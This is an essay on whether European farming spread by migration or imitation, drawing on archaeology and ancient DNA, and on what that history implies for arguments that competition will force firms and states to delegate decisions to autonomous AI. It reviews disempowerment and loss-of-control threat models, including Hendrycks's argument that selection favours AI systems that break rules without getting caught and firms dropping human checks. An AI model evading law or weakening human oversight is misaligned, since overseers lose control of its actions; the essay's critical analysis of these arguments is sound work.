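# How Farming Spread, by Replacement or Imitation, and What It Implies for AI Adoption

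## The spread of farming and the two explanations of it

For most of their history, people were foragers, who lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. Farming, or growing crops and keeping herds, began in several regions after the last ice age, from about 12,000 years ago, and spread across most of the inhabited world over the following millennia. Archaeologists know fairly well when and where it spread, but how it spread is harder to establish. Farmers may have multiplied and moved onto new land, or foragers may have taken up farming from their neighbours. Most of the evidence comes from Europe, which has an unusually dense record of dated early farming sites and of DNA from ancient skeletons.

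### From the Fertile Crescent to the Atlantic

The farming that reached Europe began in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land from the Jordan valley through southeastern Turkey and northern Iraq to the Zagros mountains of Iran. *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions* (Fort, 2025) describes an abrupt rise in temperature and humidity there about 12,000 years ago, after which foragers began to cultivate wheat and barley. The earliest evidence of herding comes from animal bones, which show that people killed a disproportionate number of male sheep and goats, as herders do when they keep females for breeding.

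Cultivation came long before domestication, the change in plants that suits them to a farmer's field. A domesticated cereal, for instance, holds its grain until someone harvests it. According to *Between domestication and civilization*, this change took 2,000 to 3,000 years and ended in western Asia about 7500–7000 BCE. By then farmers in the region had a standard set of crops and livestock: wheat, barley, lentils, peas, chickpeas, sheep, goats, pigs and cattle. Archaeologists call this set the Neolithic package, after the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers.

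These first farmers developed farming themselves. Ancient DNA from the region shows distinct populations, one centred on Anatolia (roughly modern Turkey) and the Levant, and another on Iran and the Caucasus. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* reports that each population continued locally from foraging to farming. Farming also arose independently in China, Mesoamerica, the Andes, Near Oceania (New Guinea and the islands near it), sub-Saharan Africa and eastern North America, according to *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*. *Let's go fishing* counts at least eleven such centres in all. Foragers clearly became farmers in these places, and the dispute is about how farming spread beyond them.

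By one estimate that Fort cites, farming took some 1,500 to 2,000 years to spread from central Anatolia to the west of the peninsula. It then crossed to Europe in much less time. Farming reached Greece about 6700 BCE, and *Ancient mitochondrial diversity reveals population homogeneity in Neolithic Greece* lists early sites on Crete, in the Peloponnese and in Macedonia. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) dates the start of the expansion into Europe to about the same time, 8,600 years ago. From the Aegean, farming spread along two routes.

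The Danube route ran inland along the major river valleys. Farming had reached Serbia and Kosovo by about 8,200 years ago. According to *Mitochondrial haplogroup N1a phylogeography*, the Linear Pottery culture, named for the incised bands on its pots, formed in Hungary and Slovakia about 7,500 years ago, and its farmers spread quickly as far as the Paris Basin and Ukraine. Farther north, the advance slowed almost to a stop. The oldest Scandinavian site with cereals in the database of *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* (Fort, Pareta and Sørensen, 2018) is at the southern tip of Sweden and dates to about 6,150 years ago.

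The Mediterranean route followed the coast, where farmers must have used boats. By Fort's figures, farming spread along some 3,200 kilometres of the western Mediterranean shoreline between about 7,800 and 7,400 years ago. It slowed again away from that coast, and didn't fill Galicia, in the northwestern corner of Spain, until about 6,200 years ago.

Averaged over the continent, the front speed, the rate at which the edge of the farmed area advanced, was about one kilometre per year. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005) point out in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* that farming took more than 3,000 years, or about a hundred generations, to reach the northwest. Foragers did not disappear when the first farmers arrived. The two groups lived in the same regions for many generations and in some cases, Tsoupas and colleagues note, for thousands of years.

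### People moving or knowledge moving

Demic diffusion is the spread of farming through the population growth and migration of farmers. Farming families have more children than their fields can support, so some of those children clear land a little farther out, and the farmed area grows even if no forager takes up farming. Cultural diffusion is the spread of farming through foragers learning it, whether freely or under pressure. Seeds, animals and skills then travel while the people mostly stay where they are.

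When a forager marries into a farming village and the children grow up as farmers, farming could be said to have spread either by birth or by learning. Fort and colleagues count such marriages as cultural diffusion because they bring foragers into the farming population. Pinhasi and colleagues define cultural diffusion more narrowly, as crops and technology spreading without people moving. Much of the literature uses the wider definition, so a figure for "cultural diffusion" can include many such marriages.

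The migration explanation came first. V. Gordon Childe, the archaeologist who introduced the idea of a "Neolithic Revolution", argued that successful farming had increased the population of the Near East and put it under economic strain. In *The Dawn of European Civilisation* (first published in 1925), he argued that crops and livestock came to Europe with colonising farmers and shepherds rather than through trade or exchange. He also gave foragers a part, and Fort credits him with observing that those who took up farming would speed up the advance, since every new farmer adds to the number who might later move on.

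Radiocarbon dating, which measures the age of once-living material from the decay of its carbon, provided the first firm chronology of farming's spread. In 1965 Grahame Clark sorted the dates of 86 early farming sites into three periods and mapped them. The map showed farming arriving gradually across Europe from the Near East. This fit Childe's view, but it fit the opposite view equally well, because techniques passed from one forager band to the next would also have started in the southeast and reached the northwest last.

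The anthropologist Munro Edmonson had already taken the opposite view in 1961, when he tried to measure how fast Neolithic practices travelled, assuming that what spread was knowledge. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) traces the cultural diffusion model of the European case to his paper. Many archaeologists came to prefer that model.

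Albert Ammerman, an archaeologist, and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza, a geneticist, reopened the question in 1971. They took 53 dated sites, plotted the age of each against its distance from the Near East, and found that the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about one kilometre per year. They accepted that either mechanism, or both together, could in principle produce such a line. Yet they leaned towards migration, and Cavalli-Sforza coined the term "demic diffusion" for it, from the Greek *demos*, people. *A New Field of Research*, a history of the debate, gives four reasons:

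- The measured speed was about what one would expect of farmers who bred as fast as settlers on empty islands and moved as far as farmers in the African forest do. Cavalli-Sforza thought that a practice spreading by imitation would have gone faster, as pottery did.
- On expeditions in Africa, Cavalli-Sforza had seen how strongly foragers resisted becoming farmers.
- Some genetic markers in living Europeans changed in frequency along a gradient that had one extreme in the Near East.
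- In Italy, Ammerman had found a break in stone tools between the last foragers and the first farmers, and almost none of the early open-air farming settlements had any trace of foragers beneath them.

These reasons are not equally strong. The second applies to prehistoric Europe only by analogy. The third looked strong but proved hard to interpret, because Pinhasi and colleagues concede that several processes can create a genetic gradient and that the gradient does not show when it formed. The fourth is the kind of evidence an archaeologist would want, but it covered only one country.

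In the debate over Scandinavia, as Fort and colleagues describe it, the change at any one place should take a few generations if migrants brought farming, but several hundred years if local foragers adopted it. Some places do suggest piecemeal adoption. Fort notes that a few sites on the northern coast of Spain have pottery but no domesticated plants or animals, which would fit foragers who took only one item of the farming package. Evidence of this sort could support either mechanism in one valley without settling the question for a continent. Many archaeologists continued to reject a large role for migration for about four decades. Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding, since some of them thought Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza attributed the spread entirely to migration, when the two had repeatedly said that foragers must have joined in to some extent.

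### What ancient DNA can measure

Until the 2000s, geneticists studied the spread of farming through living people, born some eight thousand years after it happened. In the 1980s they concluded from the blood groups and proteins of modern Europeans that migration had mattered a great deal. Around 2000, many of them concluded from modern mitochondrial DNA that it had not. Ancient DNA has since shown why the later conclusion was wrong. Modern Europeans have a good deal of ancestry that does not come from early farmers, and geneticists had attributed it to local foragers. Fort and colleagues explain that most of it arrived with later migrations.

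DNA from the skeletons avoids this problem. Geneticists extract it from bone or teeth, read it at a very large number of positions where people differ, and compare the result with reference groups, or source populations. For early European farmers, they usually use two source populations. The first is early farmers from Anatolia and people closely related to them. The second is the foragers who lived in western and central Europe before farming, whom geneticists call Western Hunter-Gatherers. These two populations had been separated for so long that many genetic variants were common in one and rare in the other.

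Suppose that a genetic variant has a frequency of 80% among Anatolian farmers and 20% among western foragers. If its frequency in a later village is 65%, the village looks like a blend of three parts farmer to one part forager, since three-quarters of 80 plus one-quarter of 20 is 65. A single variant is poor evidence, because frequencies also change by chance from one generation to the next, a process called genetic drift. Programs such as qpAdm therefore use the pattern of drift across the whole genome. They look for the mixing proportions that best reproduce this pattern and test whether the proposed sources can reproduce it at all. LaPolice and colleagues analysed the 618 Neolithic Europeans for whom a mixture of these two sources was a plausible fit.

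*A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* cites an estimate that early farmers in Spain had more than 95% Anatolian ancestry. Finer genetic comparisons can also distinguish the two routes. According to *The genetic history of Portugal over the past 5,000 years*, Neolithic skeletons from Portugal and Spain share more genetic drift with early farmers from Croatia, Italy and southern France than with those from Germany and Austria, as expected from the archaeology of the coastal route.

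A source population is a simplification, however, because it has mixed ancestry itself. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* models the early Anatolian farmers as a mix of local foragers and a group related to the first farmers of Iran. The "Anatolian farmer ancestry" in a German skeleton therefore comes largely from foragers who had taken up farming a few thousand years earlier.

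Two parts of the genome pass down without mixing. Mitochondrial DNA comes from the mother alone, and the Y chromosome passes from father to son. Each traces a single line of ancestors, which geneticists sort into families called haplogroups. Most European foragers belonged to the mitochondrial haplogroups U4 and U5, which the first studies did not find in early farmers. This contrast, published in 2009, did much to turn opinion towards migration. Where farmers and foragers had children together, the two lines can also show which group the women came from and which the men came from. *Genetic transitions in the Neolithic and Bronze Age at Mas d'en Boixos* describes a man in a Neolithic grave in Catalonia whose maternal line probably came to Europe with the first farmers and whose paternal line was of a kind found among European foragers.

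However, a single genetic lineage can be badly misleading. About a quarter of the first early farmers whose DNA geneticists sampled had the mitochondrial haplogroup N1a, which is now very rare in Europe. In 2005, the geneticists who found this suggested that modern Europeans descend mainly from foragers who had learned to farm, but they had no forager DNA to check this against. When forager DNA became available four years later, it also differed greatly from that of modern Europeans, and the simpler explanation was that N1a had become rarer over the millennia.

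All these methods trace descent, and LaPolice and colleagues state that DNA does not directly reveal behaviour, culture or the mechanism of an expansion. Artefacts and the isotopes in a person's bones can fill some of this gap by showing whether that person lived on domesticated plants and animals, as Penn State's *Ancient DNA reveals farming spread through migration, locals slow to adopt it* explains. A skeleton with forager ancestry and a farmer's diet is good evidence that the person or an ancestor went from foraging to farming, but it does not show why. Whoever made the change may have admired the neighbours' harvests, married one of the neighbours, gone hungry when the game ran out, or been a captive. A cemetery with no forager ancestry does not reveal motive either, since foragers may have refused to farm, farmers may have kept them out, or the valley may have had hardly any foragers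 in it.

Ancestry is only indirect evidence of how farming spread. Simulations by LaPolice and colleagues show that farming can spread mainly by migration without much ancestry turnover, or change in where a region's people descend from. Farmers at the edge of the expansion who absorb a few foragers in each generation pass that ancestry on to the next settlement, which absorbs a few more, so forager ancestry builds up as farming spreads.

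Some writers on AI see a precedent in this history. If the foragers who declined to farm lost their land to farmers and left few descendants, their freedom to decline did them very little good. On this view, a firm or state that refuses to hand its decisions to autonomous AI may likewise go out of business or be overpowered, so competition in effect makes the handover compulsory. The parallel holds only if the foragers who disappeared did so because they did not farm, and a percentage of Anatolian ancestry cannot establish that.

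## The claim that competition will make delegating to AI compulsory

Delegation means handing decisions to an AI system that acts without a person approving each step. The compulsion claim is that competition will leave no real alternative to delegation, even if no law or army forces it. Rivals would delegate for their own advantage, and a non-adopter (a person, group, firm or state that declines a practice others have taken up) would then be unable to carry on as before. Most people who make the claim are trying to prevent this outcome.

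### Technology opens the door, and rivals do the pushing

The general idea is older than modern AI. From the 1960s to the 1980s, scholars such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner wrote about technology as if it had a direction of its own and people had little control over it. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied particular inventions and found that their designs were chosen by people, who had competing ideas of what a bicycle or an aeroplane should be and could have settled on something else. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, wrote his thesis on this dispute and went on to direct frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He explained his own position in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

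Dafoe argues that "military–economic competition" forces people to adopt new technologies. He accepts a famous saying against technological determinism, the view that technology drives history. According to the saying, technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group gains an advantage from it, pressure from that group eventually reaches all the others. They either adopt the technology or lose their resources to that group.

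Dafoe pictures this as several levels of selection. Near the bottom, psychology and culture mostly determine what happens, so what two people decide to build this afternoon depends on their own ideas. But anyone who wants a new way of living to last and spread must compete for resources. War is a further constraint, because for most of history even a society that had enjoyed centuries of peace eventually faced an armed neighbour. At the top is the environment, since a society can beat all its rivals and still fail to sustain itself where it lives. Dafoe had set out the theory in a 2015 paper. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) summarise it as the view that competition constrains large-scale outcomes even if everyone is free, locally and for a time, to make uncompetitive choices.

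Farming is one of Dafoe's examples. He says the health and welfare of the median person probably declined from the agricultural revolution to the Industrial Revolution, and that farming also gave rise to inequality and warfare. He takes this as a sign that history is not just the sum of what people try to achieve. That seems right, but it doesn't show that competition compelled people to farm. A practice that leaves people worse off can spread because rivals force it on them, but also because the first adopters gain and their descendants are harmed, or because nobody foresees the harm.

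Kulveit and colleagues quote a blunter version of this claim from a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues on competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

### How the claim applies to AI

Hendrycks (2023) tells the AI version as a story in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and labels it speculative and far from certain. Companies start by giving AI systems emails and administrative work, and people check the output. After months or years in which the checkers find nothing to correct, the companies drop the checks to save money. A system that used to write advertisements from detailed descriptions is now told just to come up with the next campaign. To follow such loose instructions, it may need access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. If the systems are highly skilled at this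 work, Hendrycks writes, companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted", and those that go along will expand their influence.

The natural selection in Hendrycks's title refers mainly to a second process, which acts on the AI systems themselves. He argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to do better, and companies will copy it. If he is right, firms that delegate under pressure will delegate to less and less scrupulous systems. But this argument concerns which systems adopters end up with, and it could be true even if firms could easily decline to delegate.

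Kulveit and colleagues explain in more detail why a firm that keeps people in charge would fall behind. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resources. A firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, but each human expert takes years to train. Employing people also means paying minimum wages and social security contributions and meeting safety standards, and AI carried few comparable costs when they wrote. Finally, as workers and firms come to expect automation, they stop investing in human skills, which makes people a worse alternative to AI.

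They argue that states will feel similar pressure from one another in defence, economic planning and diplomacy. Rulers also have a motive to delegate that has little to do with foreign rivals, which is that an AI bureaucracy, if it stays under control, does not form its own power base or challenge authority out of conviction. A government that delegates for this reason does so by choice, and competition may have played no part.

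Giving up AI may be harder than never adopting it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, argues that once AI-managed operations set the pace, firms will need still more AI to keep up. It also argues that people will lose the skills to take over again, and that switching the systems off will become as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. Armed forces will be in the same position, it says, because a force without such systems would be outmatched.

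Other writers differ in how confidently they state the claim. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) says competitors hand over control "because they cannot afford not to". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a handover that is voluntary at every step and says only that competition "might ensure" automation whether or not people gain from it. It also credits competition without coercion with much of human progress, so competitive pressure does not necessarily harm a firm.

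Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the strongest version of this claim, and they alone welcome the prospect. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They consider the choice between AI tools that assist workers and autonomous agents that replace them false, because agents are so much more useful that somebody will build them.

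Much of their evidence concerns invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had intensive agriculture, street grids and bureaucracies. Farming fits this pattern, since it arose independently in at least eleven places. Repeated invention shows that people tend to find what can be found. But the compulsion claim depends on whether a neighbouring group that saw the invention and didn't want it could have gone on without it, and we can't learn that from repeated invention.

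### The argument in four premises

Taken together, these texts contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Delegation gives an advantage. A firm or state that hands decisions to AI outperforms one that keeps people in charge of them.
2. The advantage turns into growth at non-adopters' expense. Adopters take customers, investment, territory or power that non-adopters would otherwise have had.
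3. Non-adopters have no lasting shelter. No niche, border, law or loyal clientele protects them for good.
4. Competitors cannot jointly hold back. No agreement or authority will keep all of them from delegating.

So delegation is compulsory.

The argument needs all four. If delegation brings no real advantage, the rest of the argument fails. If adopters grow by serving new markets, their rivals become smaller by comparison but lose nothing. A non-adopter with a secure shelter can stay as it is while others grow. And if competitors can jointly refrain from delegating, none of them has to face a rival that delegates.

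All these writers accept the first two premises in some form. Dafoe applies them to useful technologies in general, and Hendrycks says the advantage depends on how skilled the systems become. They say less about shelter from competition, and mostly imply that there is none. Dafoe says the pressure reaches everyone "eventually", and his main example is Japan, whose isolation lasted until Western warships ended it. Kulveit and colleagues add that the usual protectors are also under pressure. A state might shield human workers from the market, for example, but companies that profit from AI will use their money to influence the state.

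The writers disagree most about whether competitors can hold back together. Barnett and colleagues say outright that they can't. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium on AI development because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. But it also proposes that states deter one another from reckless development by threatening sabotage, which is another way of holding back. Hendrycks allows that "unprecedented" coordination could prevent the competitive struggle. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps and to depend on international coordination, but still think intervention is possible. *Keep the Future Human* is, according to its subtitle, about why and how to close the gates to AI of human level and beyond. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a globally coordinated humanity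 could limit its deployment of AI to what was safe.

Most of them think delegation will become compulsory unless competitors find some way to restrain themselves or each other, which is a weaker claim than the argument's conclusion. Only Barnett and colleagues leave out that condition, and they have a business that depends on the outcome.

### Using AI and delegating to it

A manager who asks an AI system for a sales forecast and then decides how much stock to order is using AI without delegating the decision. If the system places the order itself, the manager has delegated. Evidence that AI makes firms more productive usually covers a mixture of the two, but the claim that competition will make AI compulsory concerns only delegation.

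Writers who make this claim do not always distinguish using AI from delegating decisions to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* begins with firms that refuse to "rely on AI to guide decisions", which describes use, but within a few lines it describes AI decision-makers replacing human managers, which is delegation. Barnett and colleagues warn that any nation that chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. But a nation could avoid this by using AI while still requiring people to make the decisions.

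The claim depends on there being a reason why removing the person should be profitable. Barnett and colleagues offer one, using the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of people. But a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once, without any human cleaners. The same reasoning applies to decisions if a person's time or speed limits how many a firm can make.

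Still, a person who approves decisions may also catch mistakes. Suppose each check costs *c* in wages and delay and catches a serious mistake with probability *p*, and each mistake it catches would have cost the firm *L*. Dropping the check then saves money when *c* is greater than *p* × *L*. If a check costs $5 and stops a $1,000 mistake once in a thousand orders, it saves an average of $1 per order, so the firm loses $4 per order by keeping it. In Hendrycks's story, *p* falls as the systems improve, while in the cleaning example *c* is high because the person holds up a thousand machines.

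In some fields *L* is enormous. Dafoe says that human review becomes much more important when an AI system controls weapons. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, says that AI-run armed forces could go through a whole crisis in minutes, which discourages people from giving AI important national security decisions. A state might conclude that delegating such decisions would put it at a disadvantage even against a rival that had delegated them. But speed could be decisive in a war, and then the delay in *c* would do more harm than the mistakes that review prevents. The formula also assumes that the firm bears the losses from its own mistakes. If customers or bystanders bear them, competition will push a firm to drop checks that are well worth having.

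Delegation can also stop partway. Dafoe describes the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms set off a sell-off that wiped out trillions of dollars on paper before emergency stops halted trading. He says such crashes still happen often, and exchanges deal with them by stopping trading and unwinding the deals. Financial firms handed split-second decisions to machines within limits that apply to everybody.

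The distinction between delegating and not delegating can also be unclear when people still approve every decision. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally make every decision but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. These politicians approve each step, so by the definition used here they have not delegated. But if they never reject the advice, it is hard to say what their approval would add. Counting only the decisions made without human approval will therefore underestimate how far delegation has gone.

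### What "compulsory" can mean

These texts variously describe non-adopters as disadvantaged, outpaced, outmatched, outcompeted or displaced. These outcomes differ in severity, so it helps to separate three degrees of compulsion.

In the mildest sense of "compulsory", those who decline to adopt earn less or work harder but carry on, as a craft bakery does beside a bread factory. In a stronger sense, they survive but lose influence, and others increasingly decide how the world around them works. In the most severe sense, they cease to exist: the firm closes, the state falls, or the group dies out or breaks up.

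A group can lose influence even as it gets richer. Suppose adopters and non-adopters start with economies of equal size, and the adopters' economy grows by 10% a year while the non-adopters' grows by 2%. After thirty years, the non-adopters' economy is about 80% larger, but its share of the total has fallen from a half to about 9%. It would shrink in absolute terms only if the adopters took something from the non-adopters, such as customers, workers or land.

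Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction for humanity as a whole. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or get richer while losing influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The paper gives the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative disempowerment. Some of their cultures are in certain ways more vibrant than ever, with new tools and wider audiences, but remain marginal within modern states.

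The degree of compulsion required depends on the conclusion being drawn. A prediction that humanity will lose control of its future requires only the middle grade. If those who decline to delegate no longer matter, the adopters' choices settle the outcome, however many non-adopters remain. Someone who tells a particular firm or country that it has no choice is making a stronger claim. A country might reasonably accept a smaller share of world output in order to govern itself, and delegation would not be compulsory for that country.

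The effects of being outcompeted also depend on what ceases to exist. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of selection outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. The company carried on by copying its rival, and its new browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Similarly, when a firm goes bankrupt for refusing to delegate, its employees may find work elsewhere. Being outcompeted would have very different consequences for a people with nowhere else to live.

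### Objections to the argument

One objection is that although everybody will delegate to AI, nobody will lose control by doing so. Shareholders who hire a capable manager do not become powerless, and an AI system that faithfully did what its owner wanted might leave the owner better placed than before. Kulveit and colleagues reply that faithful systems are not enough. Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines needs them much less, even if every machine follows its instructions. This is a serious reply, but it concerns the consequences of delegation, and one could accept the objection in full and still think that delegation was compulsory. *human agency at stake*, an essay written in response to the debate over Mechanize, roughly argues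 that automation is inevitable but that its inevitability is not what curtails human agency.

A more damaging problem is the step from "someone will do it" to "everyone must". Barnett and colleagues list failed attempts to suppress a technology. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press through licensing and censorship, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. In each case, people who wanted the technology got it despite a government's efforts to restrict it. None of the cases shows a group being forced to adopt a technology it did not want. Barnett and colleagues' best example is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Yet most countries have never built any and have survived, some of them under an ally's protection.

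Barnett and colleagues also discuss two technologies that people did largely forgo. They explain that the United States could hold back on nuclear power because coal, gas and other sources supplied electricity about as well, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage. Both explanations are plausible, but they limit the claim to technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages and no good substitute. A defence of premise 1 therefore has to show that delegation is one of these technologies, and for many decisions AI under human supervision is an obvious substitute.

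Others dispute the idea that technology follows a fixed path. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that people can influence which technologies come first. *No True Scotland* collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, which suggests that more options were workable than one would naively assume, though it also questions how much such cases can tell us about modern technology. Dafoe is sympathetic to steering technology but doubts how often it works, because someone has to find two feasible paths at a point where a little effort decides between them, and then foresee where each one leads. Even successful steering would not refute the compulsion claim, since competition could still force people to adopt whatever technology arrived. But if steering brought tools for checking what an AI system is doing before the most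 capable systems arrived, rivals would find it easier to trust one another to hold back.

Wiblin questions how tightly competition constrains states. Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion has little influence on its housing policy. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that this can alter the upper levels of selection, but he replies that fear of falling behind an adversary still moves governments to reform. Protection from competition is therefore a matter of degree. A state with a secure deterrent, or a firm with a captive market, has some margin for inefficiency, and delegating to AI becomes compulsory for it only when the advantage of delegating exceeds that margin.

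Competition can compel people without destroying any non-adopters, because leaders can imagine defeat and change course in advance, much as engineers in Dafoe's example test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building aircraft and watching them crash. But leaders who imagine wrongly will change course too. If every firm delegates because it believes its rivals are about to, the belief will look correct even if declining would have done no harm. Dafoe admits that one could equally say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness drives such behaviour.

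For this reason, universal adoption of AI agents would not by itself prove the compulsion claim. Firms might delegate because they had to, because it was fashionable, or because they liked the results. To tell these reasons apart, we need cases in which some declined and others adopted, followed for long enough to see what happened. Dafoe chose Japan because it was an unusually clean case of this. The spread of farming offers many more cases, since foragers in much of Europe lived near farmers for generations before they took up farming, moved away or disappeared.

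## Two ways a practice becomes common: its users multiply or others copy it

Suppose one family in a hundred farms in some valley, and a few centuries later ninety-nine in a hundred do. The farming families may have had many descendants while the forager families dwindled, or the forager families may have stayed and taken up farming one after another. Researchers in cultural evolution, who use methods borrowed from biology to study how customs and skills change, have modeled both processes.

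### Replacement and imitation

In selection by replacement, a practice becomes common because the groups that use it grow and the others shrink or vanish. No group has to change its ways. In selection by imitation, a practice becomes common because existing groups copy it, and in the pure case every group survives at its old size.

Whether a practice spread by replacement or imitation can depend on whether one counts households, clans, villages or firms. If a forager band breaks up and its families move into a farming village, the village has replaced the band, but the families have imitated the villagers. Theorists classify such moves differently. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, treats them as a form of copying, in which people join a successful group and then adopt its behaviour. *Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to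 address the sustainability challenges* lists them as a separate process. Either classification works, but "farming spread by replacement" means little unless the writer specifies what replaced what. Smith, for instance, gives agriculture replacing foraging as a clear case of competition between groups. That is true of the outcome, but it doesn't show how many of the foragers became farmers.

The word "because" matters in these definitions, since a practice can also spread when its users have some other advantage. The farmers who settled central Europe brought wheat and pots with incised bands, and both became common together, although the bands provided no food.

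Neither process reliably favours what is good for people. Replacement favours whatever makes groups larger or longer-lived, even if their members are hungrier and work harder. Imitation favours whatever people notice and want. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares copying to contagion, since a practice can spread from person to person whether it helps or harms them.

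### Copying people who do better

Much of the theory comes from Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an environmental scientist. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) lists several rules people may use to decide whom to copy, such as copying the majority, the prestigious or the successful. A forager who copied the successful, a rule also called payoff-biased copying, would take up farming if farmers seemed to live better than foragers.

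*Dual Inheritance Theory* describes an experiment in which players could imitate one another's decisions. They tended to imitate players with better results, and did so most often when they had just entered a new environment and were unsure what would work. Imitation remained common even when the players were competing. In a review of the wider evidence, Smith finds that people copy flexibly, with their own earnings in mind, and finds little sign that they generally follow the majority.

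Boyd and Richerson showed in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002) how a norm can spread from one group to another by copying. In their model, there are many neighbouring groups, each with a norm that persists because people do better when they act like the rest of their group. One group has a norm that leaves its members better off. Some people in a neighbouring group copy it, and once enough of them do, following the new norm becomes the better choice there too. Under plausible conditions, the norm can spread rapidly this way without any group dying out. Good norms from different groups can also combine, whereas a group's norms may be lost if it dies out.

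Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, questions whether this is group selection, because a norm would seem to need some advantage for individuals to catch on in a new group. A practice that helps a whole village but leaves the first household to try it worse off will indeed spread poorly by payoff-biased copying. Smith notes that within a group, people who copy the successful will often copy freeloaders, who enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Replacement is not limited in the same way, because a village can outgrow its neighbours thanks to a custom that no single household would have chosen.

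### How fast replacement worked in New Guinea

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, tested whether replacement happens often enough to change a culture. They used ethnographers' records of wars between clans in New Guinea, where people lived by gardening, to estimate how often clans ceased to exist. According to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, they found that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans ended in each 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7%. The figure was 18% among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented peoples. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, cite a lower rate from the same study, 10% every 25 years.

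Soltis and colleagues calculated that even at these high extinction rates, a custom that helped clans survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region. Replacement alone could therefore explain changes over millennia, such as the gradual growth of societies since the last ice age, but not a change that took a few decades.

The calculation shows what the extinction rates would allow, but it does not trace how any particular custom spread. Richerson and colleagues concede that the New Guinea records had little information about which customs the winning clans had and the losing ones lacked.

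The records are clearer about what happened to the defeated clans. Most of their members survived, fled and joined other clans, often ones in which they had relatives. A geneticist who sampled the region before and after might find hardly any change in ancestry, even though many clans had disappeared as social units.

Turchin adds that the result depends on group size. Clans often vanished, but peoples with their own language very rarely did, and New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. Most of the fighting was between clans that shared a language, so even intense competition did little to spread one people's way of life at the expense of another's.

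### One equation for both processes

Let *p* be the adopters' share of a population. Suppose first that nobody copies anybody, and that the number of adopters grows at a rate *a* per year and the number of non-adopters at a rate *n*. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters, *p*/(1 − *p*), then grows at the rate *a* − *n*. If we write *s* for this difference, a line of calculus gives the change in the share:

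*dp/dt* = *s* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose instead that nobody's family grows or shrinks, and that people meet at random. How often adopters meet non-adopters is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). These meetings are rare at first, when there are few adopters to copy, and at the end, when few non-adopters are left. If each side sometimes copies the other but non-adopters switch more readily, the adopters' share again grows at the rate *s* · *p*(1 − *p*), where *s* is the net rate of copying. Payoff-biased copying makes *s* positive when adopters visibly do better.

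This is a simple case of the replicator equation. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) recommend the equation for studying mixed populations of people and AI systems, and propose research on how delegation to AI evolves.

The equation produces an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and steep in the middle. For the practice to go from a 1% share to a 99% share, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The ratio grows exponentially at the rate *s*, so this takes ln(9,801)/*s*, or about 9.2/*s*.

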